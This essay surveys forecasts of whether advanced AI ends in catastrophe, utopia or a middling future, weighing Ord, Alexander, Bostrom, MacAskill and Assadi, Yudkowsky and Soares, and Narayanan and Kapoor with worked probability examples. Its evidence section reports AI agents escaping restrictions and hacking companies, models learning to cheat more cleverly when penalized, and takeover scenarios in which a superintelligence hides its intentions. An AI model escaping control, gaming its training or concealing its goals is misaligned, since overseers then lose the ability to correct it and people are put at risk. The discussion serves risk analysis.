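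In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who heads an AI company, recalls an earlier essay in which he said AI could bring enormous advances in biology, economic development and global peace. He then sets out the risks and says he believes deeply that humanity can prevail.

All these people deny that the outcome is settled, but most of them haven't said how likely they think a middling future is. Someone who expects either paradise or extinction could agree with nearly everything Irving, Turner and Amodei wrote. Their statements are good evidence against a narrow forecast, but fairly weak evidence for preferring a spread-out distribution to a two-peaked one. Alexander's numbers are better evidence for the spread-out shape, but they come from only one person.

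### When some of the experts reason badly

Ord's argument from disagreement applies to people who are equally reliable, and the people who disagree about AI may not be. If two mechanics disagree about a car and one of them misdiagnosed the last six cars he examined, the owner should mostly listen to the other.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander says that Pinker seems to have thought it implausible that AI would get more intelligent than it already was, at each new generation of OpenAI's GPT language models since GPT-2 in 2019. If that is fair, a forecaster should give less weight to Pinker's doubts about further progress. His record matters less for whether very capable AI would be dangerous. Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Someone could underestimate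 GPT-6 and still be right that intelligence alone doesn't give a machine the power to take over.

It takes very little respect for an opponent to move a confident forecast a long way. Suppose you would put p(doom) at 5% on your own reasoning, and you know someone who puts it at 95%. If you give their view a weight of 20% and yours 80%, your p(doom) becomes

(0.8 × 5%) + (0.2 × 95%) = 23%.

If your own estimate is 5%, you can keep it at or below 10% only by giving the pessimist's 95% a weight of less than about 6%. A pessimist who gives your view a weight of 20% would likewise have to come down from 95% to 77%. So critics of Ord's argument need to show that almost nobody on the other side deserves to be taken seriously, not just that some of them are less reliable. The record doesn't support that claim about either side.

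Both sides can use this argument. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog criticized Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares for being too confident of doom. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* replies that the blogger is more confident that things will be fine than the average expert, and vastly more confident than people he respects, including Alexander. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, and the reply adds that they can argue this without arguing that everybody should be more than 90% sure of it.

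Choosing the weights is still a matter of judgment. Alexander says most alignment specialists are more pessimistic than he is, while ordinary people, ordinary AI experts and common sense are on the other side. He gives the two sides about equal weight, so his estimate stays at 20%. The specialists know the technical problems best, but their agreement is weaker evidence because people already worried about AI are more likely to become alignment specialists. A reader who weighed these considerations differently could end up some way from 20%, with just as wide a distribution.

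### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 should have changed

Evidence has already greatly changed forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person in all areas, will arrive. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time left fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. Many people with long timelines now say 10 or 20 years, but they used to say there was no sign of AGI arriving in the next 30. Since 2023, Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved later and Erdil's earlier.

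Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, list events of the past year that they think support their case. AI agents became able to do software tasks that take a programmer hours, and by March 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could hack as well as a nation-state. Results like these should have considerably lowered the probability people assign to AI stalling at the level of a helpful chatbot.

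Forecasters haven't fixed a date for when AI will automate AI research. Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, expects full automation in anything from several months to several years, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*. OpenAI predicted that its systems could do this within 18 months. In November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that we might or might not have superintelligent AI researchers within a year.

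Christiano's range is far narrower than Ord's, though it is for an earlier milestone. Anyone who accepts it will find it hard to keep as much probability as Ord does on the second half of this century, but there are still reasons to keep some. Alexander thinks that a shortage of computing power around 2028 might slow progress more than people expect, or that AI might hit some kind of wall. Even if neither happens, he thinks it is as likely as not that AI will take more than ten years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them.

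The evidence on AI safety is mixed. Hubinger wrote in November 2025 that he thought most current language models were pretty well aligned, but that he was still very worried about future ones. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that AI agents began escaping from their restrictions inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July.

In the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that an attack by AI agents on the AI company Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. He also says that when developers penalize models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he thinks the chance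 of a takeover would be something like a coin flip.

The invented forecaster with four levels of difficulty illustrates how such evidence should affect a wide forecast. Suppose she thinks the chance of seeing mostly well-behaved models at this stage is 90% if safety is easy, 80% if it is moderate, 60% if it is very hard and 40% if it is nearly impossible. She multiplies her probability for each level by the matching chance and rescales the results to add up to 100%. She then does the same for the escapes, which she thinks had a 10% chance of happening if safety is easy, 30% if it is moderate and 50% if it is very hard or nearly impossible.

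| How hard safety is | At the start | After the well-behaved models | After the escapes as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 36% | 13% |
| Moderate | 40% | 43% | 47% |
| Very hard | 20% | 16% | 30% |
| Nearly impossible | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Resulting p(doom) | 23% | 17% | 29% |

She now thinks it is much less likely that safety is easy, but her forecast is still wide, and her probability for "nearly impossible" is back where it started. The escapes didn't help her distinguish between the two hardest levels, because she thought escapes were equally likely at both. She learned only a little from today's models behaving well, because she thinks models might behave well now even if safety gets very hard once they are smarter than the people checking them. That is probably the main reason Hubinger can like the current models and still worry.

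Her numbers are made up, and someone who thought the escapes were almost certain at any careless company would change their forecast less. But the real evidence seems to merit a similar response. The past two years should have made people doubt that AI will fizzle and that safety will take care of itself, but they provide much less evidence about whether people will solve the safety problem if it is hard.

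Some of the width would remain even if researchers understood the technical problem perfectly, because the outcome also depends on what people do. Alexander's 20% assumes that companies keep working on safety about as much as they do now. If only ordinary corporate incentives drove them, he would say 50%. He also thinks p(doom) would be about 20 percentage points lower with a very good alignment team that had plenty of computing power and years to work than with a mediocre team in a hurry. No experiment today can show which kind of team will be in charge.

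### Width as an excuse

When many outcomes are credible, people may be tempted to choose the one they like and point out that experts can't rule it out. Ord expects many government ministers to do this. He compares them to a mayor who hears that there is a 20% chance the volcano next to the town will erupt next year, and carries on as if it won't because the experts consider that credible too. A wide forecast doesn't justify this, because the 20% chance of an eruption is as much a part of the forecast as the 80% chance of none. Ord also thinks governments can't wait for the uncertainty to clear up, since it probably won't until transformative AI arrives. Irving makes a similar argument about his coin flip and concludes that AI development should be paused now.

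Forecasters can also fool themselves by keeping a number because they are comfortable with it. Alexander had a p(doom) of 20% before he thought a pause in AI development was realistic. He now thinks there is a 40% chance that the US and China agree on a good one in time. If a pause removed all the danger, his p(doom) should fall to 60% of 20%, or 12%. He gives some decent reasons for not lowering it that far. A pause is more likely in worlds that were already safer, and it may mostly delay the danger. He thinks his real number is a few points below 20% if he counts the chance of a pause and a few points above it if he doesn't, and he rounds both to 20%. But he admits he may be too attached to a figure that sounds neither too high nor too low.

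It helps to work through the future you would rather not think about. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a good outcome, with a shorter workweek and universal basic income, then supposes instead that the arrival of AGI went very badly and asks how that could have happened. An optimist who can't think of any plausible answers has a reason to be confident, but one who thinks of several should probably move some probability to bad outcomes. Pessimists could do the same with a good outcome.

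Gowers took his own uncertainty about AI seriously. Until recently he worried much more about climate change than about AI, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI. When the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked him to join its scientific advisory panel, Gowers said he wasn't an expert and was less concerned than Tsimerman. He accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and with so much at stake he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question.

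## The case for two separate peaks, and the case against them

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has offered reasons to expect a two-peaked forecast, something like Amodei's 25% and 75%. On this view, the future will probably be either nearly worthless or nearly the best that humanity could achieve. The two peaks would come from how civilizations develop, not just from the scale on a chart.

The idea grew out of a rule about priorities. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, pointed out that for every year humanity delays settling space, it gives up an enormous number of happy lives that the resources out there could have supported. That sounds like an argument for hurrying. But he told utilitarians, who want to maximize total wellbeing, to care about safety instead of speed, because a delay loses a tiny part of a very long future and extinction loses all of it. (A more recent paper of his,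 which weighs the interests of people already alive, comes out mostly in favor of hurrying toward superintelligence, according to Haggstrom, a critic of the paper.)

Bostrom introduced a rule of thumb he named Maxipok in a 2002 paper on existential risks and restated it in 2013. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

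The rule treats all OK outcomes alike, so a mediocre future counts as much as paradise. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objected that many kinds of action might affect humanity's long-term potential, and that Bostrom's argument doesn't favor reducing existential risk over the others. Bostrom himself has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. He thinks it is less useful if many roughly equally plausible scenarios vary continuously in how good they are.

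### What an action is worth

*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) calls this picture Dichotomy. It concerns the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. Dichotomy is true if the probability is concentrated in two clusters of futures, one with little or no value and one with very high value, with little in between, and if nothing anyone does can move the future out of those clusters. The last condition makes the claim much stronger than an ordinary two-peaked forecast, which might change if people worked hard to produce something in the middle.

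To see why Dichotomy matters for Bostrom's rule, they split the value of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if you do nothing, and K the average value of the future if humanity does avoid it. If you act, these become P′ and K′. Counting a catastrophe as worth nothing, your action adds

(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K).

The part before the plus sign, called existential impact, is the value of making survival more likely. The rest, called trajectory impact, is the value of improving the futures in which humanity survives.

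In their main example, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. It would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilization 5% less valuable at all future times. If the value of a surviving future without the world government is 1, forming it adds

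(1.00 − 0.99) × 1 + 1.00 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

Bostrom's rule recommends the world government anyway, because it looks only at the chance of survival.

The answer would change if the risk of extinction were 10%. The same government would then gain 0.10 and lose 0.05, so it would be well worth having. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% or more could agree with every step of the example and still accept large losses to remove the danger.

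A believer in Dichotomy would question the 5%. Over a long enough time, a civilization with an authoritarian world government either recovers and ends up close to the best possible future, or never recovers and loses almost everything. A permanent loss of 5% would place it between the clusters, where Dichotomy puts very little probability.

The value of the upper cluster also matters a great deal. Suppose survival is 80% likely and surviving futures are worth 97 out of 100 on average. Removing all the risk would add 0.20 × 97 = 19.4 points, while perfecting every surviving future would add only 0.80 × 3 = 2.4. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) puts survival at more than 80% likely but expects a surviving future to be worth less than 10. At 80% and 10, removing the risk adds 2 points and perfecting the surviving futures adds 72. He doesn't conclude that people should stop working on survival,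 because he thinks progress there is probably easier.

### Whether surviving societies converge

Extinction accounts for the lower peak because a species either dies out or survives, and if enough people survive a disaster, their descendants may be able to rebuild. The lower peak also includes some disasters short of extinction. For example, a misaligned AI might take over and create a future of almost no value while keeping some humans alive.

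We can't infer from the lower peak how the surviving futures are distributed. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would get closer to the best possible course over time. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a civilization good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value will go on to achieve 90%. They compare it to an object passing a planet, which either escapes or falls in.

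Growing wealth might produce this convergence, because people want only so much for themselves. Suppose someone's satisfaction is 100 times the natural logarithm of what she spends on herself, plus 0.001 for each dollar she spends on doing good. An extra dollar spent on herself adds about 100 divided by her personal spending, which falls to 0.001 when that spending reaches $100,000. If she has less than that, she spends all of it on herself. If she has a billion dollars, she spends 99.99% of it on doing good, although she cares about it only slightly. If future people are vastly richer than we are, most of the universe's resources might end up serving moral goals.

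MacAskill and Assadi reply that those goals could be wrong. Somebody might spend the billion on endless temples to a god who doesn't exist. Selfish wants may have no limit either, since some people may want to live as long as possible, and any number of people can compete to be the richest. Some people also have no wish to do good. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing the arguments that would change his mind.

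This is a strong reply to the idea that nearly all surviving societies converge, but great futures could still be fairly common. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that hardly any ways of shaping metal produce an airplane, yet airplanes are common because engineers were trying to build them. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse think the most likely route to a great future is that some people work out what is good and then trade with everyone else. That route could lead to a future of nearly any value, depending on how well the trade went.

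### A ceiling on value, or a few uses that beat all the others

Even without convergence, futures in which humanity survives would cluster near the top if value had a ceiling that was easy to approach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free, there are no wars, and nature has been restored. It doesn't seem sensible to trade a guarantee of this future for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, which suggests that it already has a good part of all the value there could be.

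If value has a ceiling, it rises with total wellbeing along a curve that flattens out. On one such curve, the hyperbolic tangent, a total of 1 has a value of 0.76, a total of 2 has 0.96 and a total of 3 has 0.995. A future with a thousand times more wellbeing than that is hardly any better.

The ceiling would have to be low enough for most surviving futures to come close to it, but not so low that today's world is already close, since then there would be little left to gain from the long-term future. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains many alien civilizations, anything humanity adds moves the total only a tiny distance along the curve. The curve is practically straight over that distance, so the ceiling makes no difference to what people should do.

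Bad futures are a bigger problem. Ten times as many beings in agony seems about ten times as bad, so there doesn't seem to be a limit to how bad a future can be. If there is a limit to how good one can be, the distribution of value has a long tail below zero. With roughly 10²² star systems within reach, the worst futures would be so much worse than the best ones are good that even a minuscule chance of them could make the expected value of human survival negative, which is nearly the opposite of what Bostrom's rule implies.

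MacAskill and Assadi's last argument for Dichotomy doesn't depend on convergence or a ceiling. They use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most moral value from a given amount of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per joule. If valorium is thousands of times better than nearly everything else people are likely to make, a future is either full of it or almost worthless by comparison.

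The case for this depends on how the best uses of resources compare with the uses people are likely to choose, not on how many possible arrangements of matter are worthless. MacAskill and Assadi point out that almost every arrangement of matter also fails to be a working car, but General Motors still makes cars.

There is little evidence on how much better the best experiences could be than ordinary ones. In one survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that the best experiences may be far better than ordinary ones. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the physical strength, and pleasure may work similarly. MacAskill and Assadi also ask whether you would prefer ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or a 0.1% chance of ten years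 of the best experience possible and otherwise ten years of nothing much. They think the guarantee looks better, or at least not clearly worse, so we don't seem to believe that the best possible experience is over a thousand times better than the best we know. But human brains didn't evolve to be as happy as possible, and future minds might be very different. MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic, which seems right given how little anyone knows.

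If the valorium argument is correct, the lower peak would contain common-sense utopia as well as extinction, which would surprise most people. The forecaster who scored the five categories of outcome at 0, 1, 2, 5 and 100 has a view like this, and her p(doom) of 10% is a small part of the probability in her lower peak. She and Amodei both have two-peaked forecasts, but they would put a happy, peaceful world without valorium in different peaks.

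### Divided resources

MacAskill and Assadi's more general objection applies even if valorium exists. Different groups may control different parts of space, and only some may use their share well. If a quarter of the resources go to groups that produce valorium, the future has about a quarter of the best possible value.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can change a forecast. Suppose equal powers divide everything within reach, and each has an independent 50% chance of making the best use of its share and otherwise produces almost nothing of value.

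| Number of powers | Future worth 10% of the best or less | Between 10% and 90% | Worth 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 6% | 88% | 6% |
| 10 | 1% | 98% | 1% |

The distribution has two peaks with one power and a hump in the middle with four. With 10,000 powers, the future would be worth 49% to 51% as much as the best one about 95% of the time. A defender of Bostrom could point out that surviving futures would then be nearly identical in value, so the main thing left to influence is whether humanity survives. But people could also try to raise each power's chance from 50% to 55%, which would move the whole cluster up by five points, a shift that the strict definition of Dichotomy rules out.

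Real powers wouldn't be independent. If they all copied their values from the same AI system, ten of them would behave like one, and the distribution would have two peaks again.

### Not knowing what is good

The other general objection is that nobody should be confident enough about these questions to be sure of two peaks. Suppose you think two forecasts are equally likely to be right. One has two peaks, with 30% of the probability near zero, 5% in the middle and 65% near the best. The other is spread out, with 20%, 60% and 20%. Averaging them gives 25%, 32.5% and 42.5%, so nearly a third of your probability is in the middle. The middle stays almost empty only if you are almost certain of the two-peaked forecast.

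One clever reply, which MacAskill and Assadi discuss at length, is that Dichotomy should dominate your decisions even if you think it's unlikely, because the best futures might be so much better if it's true. Say you give a 10% chance to the theory that the best uses of resources are 1,000 times as good as ordinary ones, and a 90% chance to the theory that they are only ten times as good. If an ordinary use has a value of 1, the unlikely theory contributes 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 to the expected value of the best use, and the likely one contributes 0.9 × 10 = 9.

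But the same reasoning applies to more extreme theories. A theory on which the best uses are 100,000 times as good would contribute 1,000 even if you gave it only a 1% chance, and one on which they are ten billion times as good would contribute far more at 0.1%. Unless your credence falls at least as fast as the claimed value rises, the most extreme theory you can think of will always dominate the result. MacAskill and Assadi reasonably take this as a sign that something is wrong with comparing theories in this way.

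But averaging the forecasts also requires comparing the theories. It sets the best future at 100 on every theory, and philosophers disagree about whether that is the right way to compare them. So moral uncertainty is a good reason to doubt that there are two clean peaks, but it doesn't determine how much probability belongs between them.

### Other shapes

Futures in which humanity survives could also cluster near the bottom of the range of value. In *Better Futures*, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as how happy, free and diverse its people are, so a low score on one makes the total low. Similarly, someone whose life is going well except for severe depression may not be much better off than most people. If a future has five independent factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, half of all futures are worth less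 than 0.01, the average is about 0.03, and a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48.

That forecast has one peak near zero and a long tail toward the top. The model assumes that the factors are unrelated and that nobody is trying to improve them, so it probably underestimates how well a society that thinks hard about its mistakes would do. But it is useful for showing that futures in which humanity survives don't have to be good or evenly spread.

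Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has also argued against a strong form of Bostrom's Maxipok rule, thinks MacAskill and Assadi chose too strong a version of Dichotomy to attack. In a reply reproduced in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he says he finds a weaker version more appealing, in which most things that could permanently move humanity away from the best futures would leave it with less than 10% of its potential value, and so would be existential catastrophes. This version allows some futures in the middle, such as an even split of the universe between a good civilization and a bad one, but treats them as exceptions. He also notes that Bostrom offered Maxipok as at best a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer.

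In the short personal essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*, a forecaster argues for a single broad peak. According to the essay, the standard story among people worried about AI is that a very powerful AI arrives, and either everyone dies or there is something like utopia. The forecaster instead expects the future to be more like the present, a compromise among many parties, including individual people.

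Several beliefs about AI support this. The essayist thinks progress toward an AI able to disempower humanity will be gradual, so weaker AIs will already have made the world more resilient. AI abilities are also uneven, and an AI that is superhuman at mathematics may not be superhuman at anything else. Alignment may be fairly easy, and trading with AIs may be easier than people often suppose, which makes the worst outcomes less likely. But humanity probably won't use aligned AI to pursue an extremely ambitious moral goal, which makes the very best outcomes less likely too.

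The essay states these beliefs without much argument, and its case depends mostly on the belief that progress will be gradual. If full automation of AI research takes several years, the upper end of Christiano's range, governments and companies may have time to bargain and adapt. If it takes several months, the lower end, weaker AIs may have little time to make the world more resilient, and a single developer could get far ahead of everyone else.

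### One power or many, and how long anything lasts

People who expect one AI system to end up in control have the best reason to forecast two peaks. The future would then depend on one set of goals, and if slightly wrong goals lead to a nearly worthless world, few outcomes fall between success and failure. Someone who thinks an AI's goals could be mostly right should expect middling futures even with one system in charge. So should someone who expects a human dictator, since he could be anything from cruel to benevolent. If many AIs and people share control, their different goals will probably produce a mixed outcome.

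The hump persists only if middling worlds stay middling. Suppose a middling world has a 1% chance each century of tipping permanently into either disaster or the best possible future. The chance that it is still middling after 50,000 years is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. So if nothing makes its arrangements permanent, a forecast can have one broad hump for the year 2100 and two peaks for the distant future.

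Lock-in, which makes some set of values, institutions or powers effectively permanent, would stop the tipping. MacAskill and Assadi think it is at least as likely as extinction this century. An AI that enforces a constitution could store exact copies of itself in many places and check them to confirm that its goals haven't changed. Groups that settle different star systems might also be able to hold them forever, because attacking across such distances is difficult. A dictator with only ten years in power could use them to secure another twenty, and if AGI arrives in that time, he could use it to stay in power permanently.

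In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than extinction or AI takeover. If he is right, decisions about who controls AI and space could leave humanity permanently at almost any point between the worst and best outcomes. Someone who thinks the arrangements those decisions create always break down eventually has much less reason to expect intermediate outcomes to last.

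## The case for a narrow forecast, whether of disaster or of ordinary change

To forecast narrowly, a person needs a reason to rule out most of the range. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think the way developers train AI makes a good outcome from superintelligence next to impossible, as they argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their forecast on how societies adopt new technology. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change the world a great deal, but over decades and with people in charge.

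### Predicting the ending without the route

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't predict most of the future. In a passage of their book that appears in *Book Review*, they write that they don't know when the world ends if nobody changes course, or whether we have ten years left. They claim to know only what happens to everyone if somebody builds superintelligence soon, and they think careful reasoning can make that "an easy call".

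The book includes a detailed story of how an AI might cause human extinction, but they don't offer it as a prediction. In *Resources for Part II*, part of the book's online supplement, they explain that each choice in such a story may be plausible, but that after a few of them the whole story is very unlikely. A story with ten turns, each 70% likely, has less than a 3% chance of happening exactly as told. They think the outcome is easier to predict because many different stories end in extinction.

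Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, picks out two of the book's comparisons as one of its strong passages. Anyone can safely predict that you will lose the lottery, though nobody can tell how you will choose your numbers or what the draw will be. Everybody also knows that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, without being able to say where each molecule will go.

These comparisons also answer people who say that the chance of disaster must be about 50% because nobody knows what a superintelligence would do. A lottery in which players pick six numbers out of 49 has about 14 million combinations, so someone who knows nothing about the draw should put their chance of winning at about one in 14 million.

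The lottery comparison holds only if very few of the goals a superintelligence might have leave room for people. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, by a MIRI researcher, quotes an example from the book's supplement in which developers train an AI to paint a barn red. The AI may end up caring about red barns, or instead about smooth arm movements, bright colors or approving looks from its owner. Most likely it ends up with a jumble of such preferences, any of which would have led it to paint the barn.

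Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Resources for Chapter 5* that humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem. By this reasoning, a superintelligence that wanted approving looks could probably build something that produced them using fewer resources than eight billion people do, and would want our land, energy and atoms to build it. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* they imagine an AI that loves symmetry and happens to think humans are very symmetrical, but they still expect it to find something it likes even better.

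Some people hope that an AI with partly human values would leave us part of the universe. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that giving an AI some good values is very different from giving it all of our values with a low weight, and that an AI will give people nothing unless it cares about them in exactly the right way.

This argument removes the good end of the range. To remove the middle as well, people who forecast disaster need to show that AI wouldn't stay at roughly human ability for long. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) lists advantages that an AI able to do science might have over people, such as speed, mathematical ability and skill at improving its own hardware. Training an AI also takes far more computing power than running one, so a company that had just trained one could run many copies. Any one of these advantages might be enough for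 AI to outperform humans quickly, so AI would stay at our level long enough for humanity to adapt only if none of them had that effect.

### Developers don't draw goals at random

Unlike lottery numbers, an AI's possible goals are not equally likely, because developers prefer some goals to others and train for them. The share of possible goals that are safe matters much less than how strongly training favors the safe ones. If only one goal in a million is safe, but training makes each safe goal a million times as likely as each unsafe one, the chance of getting a safe goal is about 50%.

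Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger whose criticism of the book prompted the MIRI researcher's reply, thinks training favors safe goals quite strongly. In *Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he compares training to feeding a rat when it does one thing and shocking it when it does another. The rat learns what you want, and today's AI models have mostly turned out friendly.

In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the MIRI researcher answers that training on human approval teaches an AI what people approve of, which may not be what is good for them. If slaveholders had trained an AI this way, it would have learned to argue for slavery. The researcher also thinks current models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm when they go wrong.

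A commenter on the blogger's review suggests a middle possibility that neither of them dwells on. AIs might turn out to be about as weakly aligned with us as people are with each other. They would let humans live but would not want to give up much of the universe for our benefit. The book's argument about narrow targets is meant to rule out this future, but it seems weaker here than it does against paradise, since an AI needs to care much less about people to spare them than to make them flourish.

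### Multiplying the steps

Bentham's Bulldog also objects that disaster requires several things to go wrong. He lists five things that could prevent it and estimates the chance that each one works if those before it have failed.

| What might prevent disaster | Chance that it works | Chance of disaster that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
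| Researchers find better ways to align them | 70% | 8.1% |
| An AI's failed attempt at something terrible leads people to shut it down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, and the chance that AI causes a disaster of that size in other ways, such as through misuse, at about 8%. He considers himself an optimist but still calls the 2.6% insane, because he thinks it is about as high as the risk of riding in a car driven by a ten-year-old.

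Grossi's model has four layers of protection: AI progress stalls, humanity bans dangerous research, alignment works, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

Yudkowsky criticized this kind of reasoning long before the book, in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about an even chance at each, or roughly 2% overall, and Trump won. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the fourth should go up.

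By the following March, prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, this implied about an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Someone who had read studies on overconfidence might have thought both numbers too high and lowered them, though they were reasonable.

Forecasters can make the same mistake in the other direction. The MIRI researcher imagines someone who assumes humanity must survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and who gives each year a modest-sounding 99% chance of survival. That leaves a 63% chance that everybody dies, just because the forecaster divided the future into years.

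Bentham's Bulldog says he avoids the fallacy because each of his estimates assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. But it is hard to adjust enough. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, alignment is probably harder than he thought, so researchers are less likely to solve it. If they fail too, the AI may be good at hiding its intentions, which makes a revealing near miss less likely. Lowering his estimated chance that better methods work from 70% to 40%, and that of a shutdown from 60% to 40%, raises the result from 2.6% to 7.8%.

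Even tripled, his estimate is far from certainty of doom. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, so they can ignore the first row of the table. To be 95% sure of disaster, they would need to be nearly 99% sure, on average, that each of the other four safeguards fails. They could reply that the four failures have common causes. If nobody knows how to choose a superintelligence's goals, both ordinary training and better methods fail. If it is much smarter than we are, it won't give itself away with a clumsy attempt, and it won't lose. The argument then depends on two large claims instead of four, but the reply doesn't establish either.

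MIRI's other response is that survival, not disaster, needs many things to go right. Soares has listed conditions that humanity would have to meet to survive, and concludes that there are many ways to fail. A critic in *AI doom is not only disjunctive* thinks that some of these conditions are very likely to hold, especially if the others do. Ten conditions that are each 99% likely, given the ones before, all hold about 90% of the time, so a long list of conditions doesn't by itself make survival unlikely.

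*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that counting routes to disaster can also inflate the estimated risk. Suppose there are ten routes, each with a 10% chance. Adding them gives 100%, but the correct figure is 65% if the routes are independent, and it could be as low as 10% if they all depend on the same underlying failure. Overestimating each route's probability a little will make disaster look almost certain.

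Neither the steps nor the routes show who is right. Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI could actually overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. These roughly match the last four rows of the table, and people who have studied them for years give very different answers. Their disagreement seems a good reason to take the book's ending seriously and to doubt that it is an easy call.

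### Why the change might be ordinary

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to include large changes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and they say elsewhere that their expectations about jobs are at the more aggressive end of what economists predict. They reject the idea of AI as a separate species that will bring either paradise or ruin.

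"AI as Normal Technology" divides progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organizations and laws slowly change to make good use of them. Electric dynamos were common for nearly 40 years before they did much for productivity. Factory owners benefited only after they had rearranged whole buildings around production lines, trained workers differently and given them more autonomy.

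Speeding up one stage of a process doesn't shorten the others. If a new drug takes four years of laboratory work and six years of trials on patients, and AI cuts the laboratory work to an afternoon, the drug still takes six years. Narayanan and Kapoor think many valuable kinds of knowledge have such limits, because getting them requires experiments on people or organizations. AlphaZero, an AI that plays board games, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took two decades because letting them learn by crashing would have been too dangerous.

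Software reaches people instantly, but they take time to learn to use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology noted in 2025 that almost a year after ChatGPT got models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day.

Their case for human control is separate. They think the word "intelligence" causes confusion and the important quality is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Humans have gained power by using tools, and AI is another tool, so AI should be compared with people who use AI. They doubt that AI alone would do much better than those people, except where speed decides everything, as in chess.

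In a famous story about misaligned AI, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips destroys humanity to make more. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no one would give it the chance. If you told a robot to get paperclips from the store as fast as possible, and it ran red lights and stole them, you would shut it down long before you let it run a factory. They expect companies to rely on audits, monitoring, limited access and automatic cut-offs, and they predict that much of people's work will eventually consist of controlling AI.

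The ordinary future they expect isn't especially comfortable. The Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions and crowded cities, and they think AI could bring more inequality, mass surveillance, job losses in some occupations and a weaker free press. A forecaster who agreed with them would put most of the probability between "bad" and "good" and very little on either extreme.

### What the critics accept and reject

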